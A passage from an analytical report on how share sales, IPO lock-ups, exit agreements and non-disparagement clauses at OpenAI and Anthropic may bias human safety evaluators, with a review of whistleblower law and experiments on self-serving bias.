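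In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold another $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. More than 600 people reportedly sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each under a new cap. If so, those 75 received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total, and the others averaged at most $8.3 million. These figures don't show how many of the sellers worked on safety.

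The price in a tender offer is usually fixed before staff decide whether to sell. SoftBank's $210 price matched the valuation from OpenAI's funding round two months earlier. A bad safety finding during such a sale may therefore cause the buyer to withdraw rather than lower the price. Suppose an evaluator plans to sell $10 million of shares, which would be worth only $7 million to her if she could not sell them now. A cancelled sale would cost her the equivalent of $3 million. If a strict finding raises the chance of cancellation by 10 percentage points, she expects to lose $300,000 by making it.

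She can avoid most of that loss without hiding anything if she waits until the sale has closed to make the finding. Requesting another round of tests would be enough to delay it. A cautious evaluator might request the same tests, so the effect of a coming sale is hard to detect.

### Anthropic's sales and the lock-up

In 2025 Anthropic bought back shares from current and former staff with at least two years at the company. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that they could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. An evaluator with $5 million in shares could sell only $1 million of them.

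For the next sale, in 2026, Anthropic reduced the required service to 12 months and lined up outside investors to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. The tender of April 2026 covered 179,883,540 shares at $25.9136 each, or about $4.7 billion. (Both figures seem to allow for the ten-for-one share split that extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026) dates to 17 September, since at that price a company worth $350 billion would have about 13.5 billion shares.)

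Staff apparently sold less than the buyers were ready to take. Augment, a firm that deals in private companies' shares, argues that employees hold back when a company prices its tender well below what other buyers are paying, as it thinks Anthropic did. Augment has a commercial interest in other ways of trading shares, but waiting did turn out to be the better financial choice, since anyone who sold in April received about 31% of the November offer price. An evaluator who sold in April to reduce her conflict of interest had to accept the price the company had set and gave up the later gain.

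Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 replaced occasional tender offers with a public market, but staff cannot sell freely yet because the lock-up ends in stages. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes the stages for employees, and Financial Express describes those for founders. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cover the smaller investors.

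| When | Who may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | Current and former staff, and officers and directors other than founders | 10% of their shares |
| Four dates from 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Mainly investors who each own less than 0.5% of the company | Up to about 1.3 billion shares altogether |
| After the annual results, early in 2027 | Employees | A further 35% of their shares |
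| After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May 2027 if that is earlier | Founders | Up to 29% of their locked-up shares |
| After the results for the third quarter of 2027, or on 18 November 2027 if that is earlier | Founders | The rest |

Holders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, but nobody outside the company knows how many the holders sold.

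The lock-up strengthens the case for caution by keeping *r* high. The earlier assumptions were that a delay cuts the share price by 5% and an incident cuts it by 30%. An employee who sold her 10% on the first day still holds 90%, so she gains financially from holding back a dangerous release if the chance of an incident before she can sell more is above 18.5%. Once she has sold another 35%, this threshold rises to 30.3%. For a founder who sells the permitted 29% in spring 2027, it is 23.5%. Anthropic's founders, including the chief executive, who helps make the final decision, therefore have their shares tied up for longer than the staff who advise them.

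The date of each lock-up release matters too. Anthropic is likely to decide whether to start its postponed training run, and perhaps whether to release other models, in the weeks before employees can sell a further 35%. An evaluator who wants to sell then would prefer any good news to come out in January and any bad news to wait until March. There is no sign that the company arranged its safety decisions around the sale, and it announced the delay when employees could not yet sell most of their shares.

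### Knowing about a problem before a sale

American law forbids insiders to trade on material nonpublic information, which is information that the public does not have and that a reasonable investor would consider important. A failed safeguard that will delay a major release probably qualifies, but a slightly disappointing score on one test out of fifty probably does not. An evaluator who knows about the failed safeguard generally may not sell her shares until the company has disclosed it or it is no longer material. The law also covers sales of private companies' shares, so an OpenAI employee cannot lawfully act on her knowledge of a hidden danger by selling shares to an outside investor.

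This protects buyers, but it means that an employee who learns something important may be unable to sell. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains that listed companies typically let most employees trade in windows after each earnings report. Suppose a test for dangerous abilities is due to finish on a Friday, and a window opens the following Monday. If the result is alarming, the evaluator has to keep her shares for perhaps another three months while colleagues in sales or design sell theirs. She would be better off if the test started a week later, because she could sell before learning the result.

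Someone at the company also has to decide whether the finding is material. If it is, everyone who knows about it may lose the chance to sell. Managers who plan to sell in the same window therefore have a reason to call the problem minor or to avoid hearing about it. The evaluator might also tell fewer people so that her colleagues can still sell. Either response weakens a safety framework, which depends on evaluators' results reaching senior officers quickly.

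After their first two opportunities to sell, most Anthropic employees will have to use a preset trading plan, known as a 10b5-1 plan after the American rule that permits it. The plan specifies the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Mint reports that employees can set up a plan only during a five-day window around the quarterly results, and that many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, compared with the legal minimum of 30. Companies have usually reserved this requirement for senior executives.

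Someone with a plan can keep selling after she learns of a problem, because she arranged the sales beforehand. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. They should also make it easier to share safety findings, because an evaluator can warn 200 colleagues about a dangerous model without forcing them to cancel sales they have already scheduled.

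But the plan still gives her a financial interest in when the news comes out. Suppose that in May she arranges to sell $1 million of shares in July, and in June she finds that a safeguard has failed. If the company announces this at once and the price falls by 10%, she loses $100,000 on the July sale. If it waits until August, she loses nothing on that sale. The rule requires her to act in good faith, so she could lose its protection if she deliberately delayed the news, but this would be hard to prove if all she did was ask for more tests.

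A 60-day wait reduces an evaluator's temptation to set up a plan to sell shares because of something she already suspects, since many suspicions will have become public or come to nothing within two months. The wait helps less when her concerns develop slowly. An evaluator who has gradually come to believe that the next three models will be unsafe may know nothing specific enough to be material, and can still plan her sales around that belief.

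### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is the best-known case of a pending share sale coinciding with a fight over control of an AI developer. When the board removed him in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him, staff were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Time lists the staff, "who held valuable equity in the company", among those whose pressure brought him back, along with Microsoft and other investors.

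The employees had a financial interest in what they demanded, because a buyer would probably not have paid the agreed price for a company whose staff were leaving. But the letter can be explained without the share sale. The board had given only a vague reason for removing a popular chief executive, and employees could reasonably have feared for their jobs or thought the decision a bad one. Their threat to leave also endangered the equity it might have been meant to protect, although Microsoft had offered them jobs.

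One could learn more by comparing employees who were eligible to sell with recent hires who were not. If the recent hires signed at the same rate, the sale probably had little influence. The comparison might still not settle much, because at least nine in ten employees signed, so the two groups cannot have differed greatly, and because people also sign letters when everyone around them has signed.

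When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it did not announce that the company had broken a safety commitment, so the episode cannot show how staff would react to such a finding. It does show that employees' shareholdings can limit what directors can do, even when the directors have no duty to increase profits for shareholders. OpenAI's directors depended on employees who were shareholders and could all have left within a week.

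### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of gambling with people's lives. He had spent about three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to NDTV, he had been at Anthropic for four months, so he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested.

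This is good evidence that unvested equity does not stop everyone from leaving. If he had stayed two more months, he would have received a first instalment just before a listing that many people expected to be the largest ever. He could have waited and made the same criticisms in November. His timing makes it hard to argue that he was after money, or that his warning was marketing for a company whose shares he owned.

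Coxon's case is weaker evidence of how vesting affects other people. He has not disclosed how much OpenAI equity he holds, and Anthropic's unvested shares may have mattered less to him if he was already rich. Employees who stayed for the six months and kept quiet do not appear in the news. Coxon also built models rather than judging their safety, so he did not have to choose between a strict finding and his equity.

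He kept his OpenAI shares. When Robert Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asked him why, he replied "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money". He added that he would give the money away if he thought doing so would change anything. He loses some moral authority by keeping the shares, as he admitted, but his warnings become more credible in one respect, because his shares could lose value if governments acted on those warnings and slowed OpenAI down.

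Coxon later said that he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have achieved more by staying and doing safety research. Someone else in his position could sincerely believe that and stay past the vesting cliff. An observer could not tell whether they stayed for the research or for the money.

### When selling makes dissent easier

Share sales can also free people to disagree with their employer. Suppose an evaluator with $12 million in vested shares sells $10 million of them. If a delay would cut the share price by 5% and her judgement has a one in twenty chance of deciding whether it happens, her expected loss from a strict finding falls from $30,000 to $5,000. The cash from the sale matters at least as much, because $10 million before tax equals 25 years of pay at $400,000, so she can afford to antagonise her manager or resign.

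Until the sale goes through, it has the opposite effect. If someone is about to sell $10 million of her $12 million in shares, the $2 million she will keep is too little, on the earlier assumptions, to give her a financial reason to hold back a release, even if an accident were certain. She is therefore most tempted to be lenient just before the sale and freest to be strict just after it. Large, rare sales sharpen this contrast, while small sales on a fixed schedule, as under Anthropic's preset plans, put less money at stake on any one date.

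Caps on how much each employee can sell in a tender offer limit how far it reduces the conflict of interest for those who hold the most shares. An early OpenAI employee with $50 million in shares could sell at most $10 million to SoftBank in 2024, leaving her with at least four fifths of her exposure. A colleague with $3 million in eligible shares could have removed the whole conflict by selling them all. Either might still have chosen not to sell, since staff who expect the price to triple have a strong reason to keep their shares.

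A former employee who needs the company's goodwill to sell her shares still has a reason to stay quiet. Once the lock-up has ended, a former Anthropic evaluator can sell her shares on the stock exchange whatever she has said about the company. Until OpenAI lists, a former OpenAI evaluator must generally wait for the company to organise another sale and let her take part.

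## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI not only decided which former employees could sell shares, but also told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) revealed the terms on 17 May, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, resigned. Vox published many of the documents five days later.

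### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI's staff at the time held profit participation units. To keep their vested units, departing employees had to sign a general release within 60 days. Signing a general release waives any legal claims against the company, and employers commonly offer severance pay in exchange. OpenAI offered only the units that employees had already earned.

Beyond legal claims, the agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which barred the employee from criticising the company for the rest of her life. She also could not reveal that the agreement existed. If she signed and later broke these promises, she could still lose her units.

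Some employees had far less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI said it required a signature within seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing could affect their equity. Most employees signed under this pressure.

After one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and said he could no longer take part in tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept all his units, but they would have lost much of their practical value.

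OpenAI had further powers under the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled staff equity. If it dismissed someone, it could reduce their vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could also choose who took part in tender offers. Senior executives had signed all these documents.

| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The employee must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
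| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy about the agreement, in return for units already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Holding company's incorporation papers, 10 April 2023 | Loss of vested units without a release, power to cancel the units of dismissed staff, and control over who may sell | Sam Altman, chief executive |

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI that is generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company.

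Kokotajlo expected to lose his vested equity, which Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) valued at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He wrote that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Together, the two figures imply that the family would have had at most about $350,000 left.

He could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets, because the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined still applied. He was willing to give up most of his family's wealth to keep the option of speaking later, though he wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

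OpenAI changed its policy the next month and said it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had expected to lose by not signing, but he could not have known that when he made his decision. His case shows that a strongly motivated employee could resist the pressure, but it is poor evidence of how a typical evaluator would respond, since most people in his position signed.

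In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a report that the group accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics", including the exit agreements, to stop workers from voicing concerns. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because they protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

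The letter asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That phrase covers cancelling a critic's shares, and also letting her keep them but excluding her from every tender offer. The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and protection for people who go public after other routes have failed.

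### Altman's apology and the documents

OpenAI first responded on 17 May that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked OpenAI whether this was a change, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it and should have. Kwon told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took responsibility for the delay.

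No public evidence contradicts the claim that OpenAI never cancelled vested units. But even if the claim is true, it is little help in judging how much pressure employees were under. If a threat persuades nearly everyone to sign, the company seldom has to decide whether to carry it out, so its record could be the same whether or not it was willing to cancel the units of those who refused.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to assess. Gizmodo reported that the leaked documents suggested he did know. He signed incorporation papers that contain several provisions for taking back vested equity. Chief executives can sign long legal documents without reading them closely, so his signature proves he approved the provisions but doesn't prove he noticed them. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the papers without his knowledge.

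Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, though he may have approved it as a standard form without thinking about its effect. But that spring, OpenAI's staff were still telling departing employees that their equity was at risk, so more than one department was applying a policy that the company's leaders later disowned.

This matters for safety compliance because OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A chief executive who can overlook a clause that endangers employees' vested equity could also overlook a weak assumption in a long safety report. Taking away his shares would not solve this problem, because it is separate from a financial conflict of interest.

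### The release and its exceptions

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". According to NBC Los Angeles, the company also promised not to enforce non-disparagement clauses or non-solicitation clauses, which stop people from recruiting former colleagues. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

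Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of former employees. It excluded people with mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people had such clauses. Senior staff are more likely to have the bargaining power to get one, so the exception could cover some of the people who know most about how the company made its biggest decisions.

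The memo dealt with the cancellation of vested equity and criticism of the company, but did not settle who could sell their equity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Equal pricing would not help former employees who were excluded from a sale.

In July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns, such as exclusion from tender offers. In his reply, Kwon repeated that OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms and would not cancel vested equity, but he made no commitment about tender offers.

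In June, OpenAI had promised its staff equal access to share sales, so the omission was not a refusal. But a company can revise a message to staff more easily than a written promise to senators, and OpenAI only partly kept the promise it made to staff.

### How the threat could reach serving evaluators

The leaked documents show what OpenAI demanded of departing staff. No evidence has emerged that the terms changed a compliance judgement, so any effect on evaluators who stayed is inferred.

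An evaluator who thinks her superiors are about to break a safety commitment can threaten to resign and explain why in public. OpenAI's exit terms made it more expensive to carry out this threat. Suppose she has $2 million in vested units and $1.5 million in unvested ones. If she leaves and signs the exit agreement, she loses $1.5 million and has to stay silent. If she leaves and refuses to sign, she could lose all $3.5 million. Her managers can work this out too, so they have less reason to take the threat seriously.

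The power to cancel the units of dismissed staff would also have made it riskier to stay and argue. In the earlier example, an unwelcome finding raised the chance of dismissal by two percentage points, an expected cost of $30,000 for an evaluator with $1.5 million in unvested equity. If she also had $3 million in vested units and was certain to lose them on dismissal, the expected cost would be $90,000. If the chance of OpenAI canceling them were only one in ten, the expected cost would be $36,000.

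OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. By his account, the dismissal followed a memo he had shared with the board criticising the company's security. He had also been one of the few employees who refused to sign the November 2023 letter demanding the board's resignation. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. The holding company's documents allowed OpenAI to cancel a dismissed employee's vested units without proving its reason to anyone.

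The agreements could also reduce the chance that outsiders would learn of a past breach. Much of the evidence for a compliance judgement stays inside the company, so a former evaluator may be one of the few people able to say that the company rushed a test or ignored a result. In the earlier example, an evaluator discovers an old breach. Reporting it would cut the share price by 5%, while exposure by outsiders would cut it by 15%. If the chance of exposure is 40%, silence costs shareholders 6% on average, so she is financially better off reporting. If exit agreements reduce that chance to 20%, the expected loss falls to 3%, and she is financially better off staying silent.

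The threat probably had little effect on serving staff before May 2024, because many of them seem not to have known about it. People who had signed the exit agreement could not mention it, and Vox's report caused an uproar inside the company. An evaluator who assumed that her vested equity was hers would not have softened a finding to protect it, so the terms probably influenced her only if she had read her equity documents closely or heard rumours. By the time the whole staff knew about the terms, OpenAI had promised not to use them.

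Former employees' silence also had several possible causes. They still owed the company confidentiality, and some may have wanted good references or had nothing bad to report. Leike waited several days to explain his resignation, but he did so before OpenAI released anyone from the clause. If the clause had been the main reason for their silence, many should have spoken soon after OpenAI released people from it on 23 May. The *Right to Warn* letter fits that explanation, since it appeared 12 days later and several former OpenAI employees signed it. Yet most of those who received the memo made no immediate public comment. The threat was real and coercive, but removing it did not lead many former employees to speak publicly about past safety decisions.

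### Would a court have upheld the agreement?

Under common law, a promise is generally binding only if the person who makes it receives something in return, known as consideration. A company that lets an employee keep what she already owns normally gives her nothing new. On this reasoning, a promise of lifelong silence in exchange for keeping her vested units would not bind her.

OpenAI could have answered that the departing employee never owned her vested units unconditionally. If she accepted them on terms that required her to sign a release when she left, then vesting did not give her full ownership, and she gained the right to keep them by signing. The strength of this answer depends on what she agreed to when she received the units and whether anyone had shown her the conditions.

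A release of legal claims is a much smaller promise than lifelong silence. An employee who agreed in 2021 to later sign "a release" could reasonably expect a standard document about lawsuits. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that she had also agreed to whatever else it added. Courts can also refuse to enforce terms they find grossly unfair or contrary to public policy, and a seven-day deadline would have counted against OpenAI. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

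The employee therefore probably had the stronger case, but OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them. A weak contract can still keep people quiet if it is expensive to challenge. Suppose a former evaluator has $2 million in units, an 80% chance of winning and legal fees of $300,000. If she refuses to sign and goes to court, her expected loss is $400,000 in units plus the $300,000 in fees. She may well sign, even if her own lawyer thinks the agreement is invalid.

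### Protection under existing whistleblower law

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement is enough to break the rule, even if the company never carries out the threat. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over the terms of its separation agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the same rule.

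Breaking a safety commitment does not in itself breach securities law, but it may if the company tells investors that it kept the commitment. Anthropic has made many statements about safety in its prospectus, so more of what its evaluators know could interest the SEC now that the company is listed. The rule would not protect an evaluator who took the same facts to a newspaper.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies more directly. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts to prevent certain employees from reporting dangers, and from retaliating against them if they do. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include an evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it probably would not have included Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic.

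SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or a violation of the law's other requirements. Sayidali and colleagues criticise it for protecting safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, a threshold that is hard to meet for an evaluator who has found a serious but uncertain problem. But the law also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an evaluator who reasonably believes that her company has broken its framework can report the breach without also showing that 50 people might be hurt.

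SB 53 protects an evaluator's reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not to journalists or the public. The text refers to employees without mentioning former ones. An evaluator who receives an exit agreement on her last day is still an employee, but her position is less certain if she has 60 days to sign and is still deciding in the sixth week after she leaves.

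Congress could override part of this law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House draft would displace for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, and that one author's office said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, so what evaluators would gain or lose depends on the final wording.

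### The federal bill, and whether lost equity counts as retaliation

The most ambitious proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill that the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would bar employers from punishing someone for reporting a violation of federal law. It would also cover reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic and the company has broken no law. Staff who report a weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology would be protected too.

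The bill covers former employees and contractors and forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", but it does not mention shares. If a company cancelled a former evaluator's vested units because she had warned a regulator, that would almost certainly count as discrimination in her post-employment terms. Excluding her from a tender offer for the same reason should count too, although the company might argue that it may choose who can sell shares. Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words about equity and the right to sell it.

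Kokotajlo's own case shows a larger gap. Under the bill, an employer may not punish someone "because of" a report to the authorities, Congress or a person inside the company who can act on it. Kokotajlo expected to lose his units because he would not sign a contract. If OpenAI had cancelled the units of everyone who refused to sign, it could have argued that it was treating silent and outspoken employees alike. An employee who signed could still report a danger to a regulator, because no contract could waive the bill's protections. But an employee who refused to sign because she wanted to write a critical article might have no claim.

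The available compensation might also be small. A successful claimant would receive double back pay, compensatory damages and other appropriate relief. A court can estimate the value of cancelled units, but the loss from a blocked sale is harder to assess because the claimant still owns the shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in May 2024 to $852 billion in 2026, so someone the company kept out of an early sale could now be much richer for having waited. A court might find that she suffered no loss, even if she spent two years afraid she would never be able to sell.

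It is also difficult to prove why an employee was punished. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Grassley's bill would make such cases somewhat easier for employees by borrowing the standard of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the decision. The employer would then have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

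The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from advancing quickly that month, and this bill may have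 been one of them.

If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, but the new leaders have not decided how Congress will handle these issues. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so its chances do not depend entirely on which party has the majority.

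### Anthropic's severance agreements and the present terms

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though with much less money at stake. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish responded on the online forum LessWrong to claims that Anthropic had asked departing staff to sign secret agreements. He wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had begun removing them from its standard agreements on 1 June, about two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI.

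McCandlish also said that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and admitted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He said Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns. He was the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, so he was in charge of compliance for the same safety work he was telling former staff they could criticise.

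Severance pay is normally valid consideration, because the company pays money it would not otherwise owe. Anthropic's clauses may therefore have been easier to enforce than OpenAI's, but they would have put less pressure on an evaluator. Someone who declined a $100,000 severance payment would have kept all her vested shares, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose nearly everything his family had. A clause in severance papers also matters mainly to people the company is paying to leave, because an employee who resigns in protest usually receives no severance.

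In October 2024, Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. OpenAI's release was broader, leaving most former employees free to criticise the company about anything. A former Anthropic employee with an old clause has a clear assurance only for criticism about safety. That limit could be hard to apply, because a complaint that Anthropic had misled customers about a product's reliability might concern safety, ordinary business conduct or both.

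Neither company publishes its standard exit agreement, so outsiders must infer the current terms from these statements. OpenAI's standard agreement should contain no non-disparagement clause, and refusing to sign it should not endanger vested equity, but mutual non-disparagement clauses can remain in force. OpenAI's public assurances do not establish whether the share agreements that replaced profit participation units give the company as much control over sales as the holding company's documents did in 2023.

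Outsiders have been able to check Anthropic's equity terms more easily since it went public, because a listed company generally has to file its main equity plans with the SEC. An evaluator or her lawyer can search those filings for conditions under which she could lose vested shares. OpenAI's employees learned about the conditions on their vested equity from documents that former colleagues leaked.

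## Evidence that a financial stake changes judgement

To study whether a personal stake changes judgement, researchers have assigned stakes at random in experiments and compared companies whose executives own different amounts of equity. Nobody appears to have done either with the staff of AI developers, so the evidence comes from students, auditors, chief executives, company lawyers and bank risk officers.

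### Two readings of the same lawsuit

The best-known experiments use the record of a real lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the plaintiff would receive the sum a judge had awarded on the same evidence. The students did not know the sum, which was $30,560.

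Before negotiating, each student guessed what the judge would award and wrote down the settlement they considered fair, knowing that the other side would not see either figure. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher, as McAdams (1998) recounts in a review of economic experiments on law. The students had a few dollars at stake, because each $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 in real money.

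In a second study, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues varied when students learned which side they were on. Of the pairs who found out after reading the testimony, 94% settled, compared with 72% of those who found out beforehand. The two sides' guesses differed only in this second group. The bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading the evidence. An evaluator who already owns shares when the test results come in is in a similar position to the students who knew their side before reading.

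The effect may be much smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the second study in a computer laboratory. Settlements again fell when participants knew their side first, but by substantially less, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success because the effect was in the same direction and they could trace the fall in settlements to how participants weighed the legal arguments.

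People can also become biased without any money at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students stage a Supreme Court argument about insider trading in a classroom exercise. He randomly assigned them to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or sit as a justice. Most spent 40 minutes or less on the case. More than half of the government's lawyers then predicted that the government would win, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The justices' predictions fell in between.

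### Paying people to be accurate

These students may have been loyal to their side, and might have been impartial if given a good reason to be. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this by paying people for accuracy. They put 112 participants into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent for each. The agents first gave advice that both sides could see. They then told the experimenter privately what they really thought the company was worth. Each agent earned an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation by a panel of eight professors.

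The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. They had no strategic reason to distort these valuations, because nobody in the negotiation would see them.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some received more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for further business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, and agents on the fixed fee were biased too. An evaluator paid in salary instead of equity might therefore still lean towards the company because she works for it.

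But the experiment is weak evidence that money does not matter. It had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also only a few dollars, so the result may not hold for someone with $2 million at stake.

In a further experiment with 112 new participants, every agent received the fixed $9, and the gap between the two sides was similar ($16.5 million and $11.3 million). Whether the agents had chatted with their clients or never met them made no significant difference.

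Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five accounting cases with no clear answer under the rules. They told half that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Of the rest, those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (*p* = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

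These auditors had more reason than most to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and had just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases had no right answer, so the eight-point gap might exist partly because the auditors who worked for the investor were too strict.

### Sincere bias

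The agents could have earned more by valuing the company impartially, so they probably believed their private figures. They also underestimated how much their role had influenced them. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These estimates imply a gap of about $1 million between the two groups, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. In the experiment with fixed pay, 57% of agents bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

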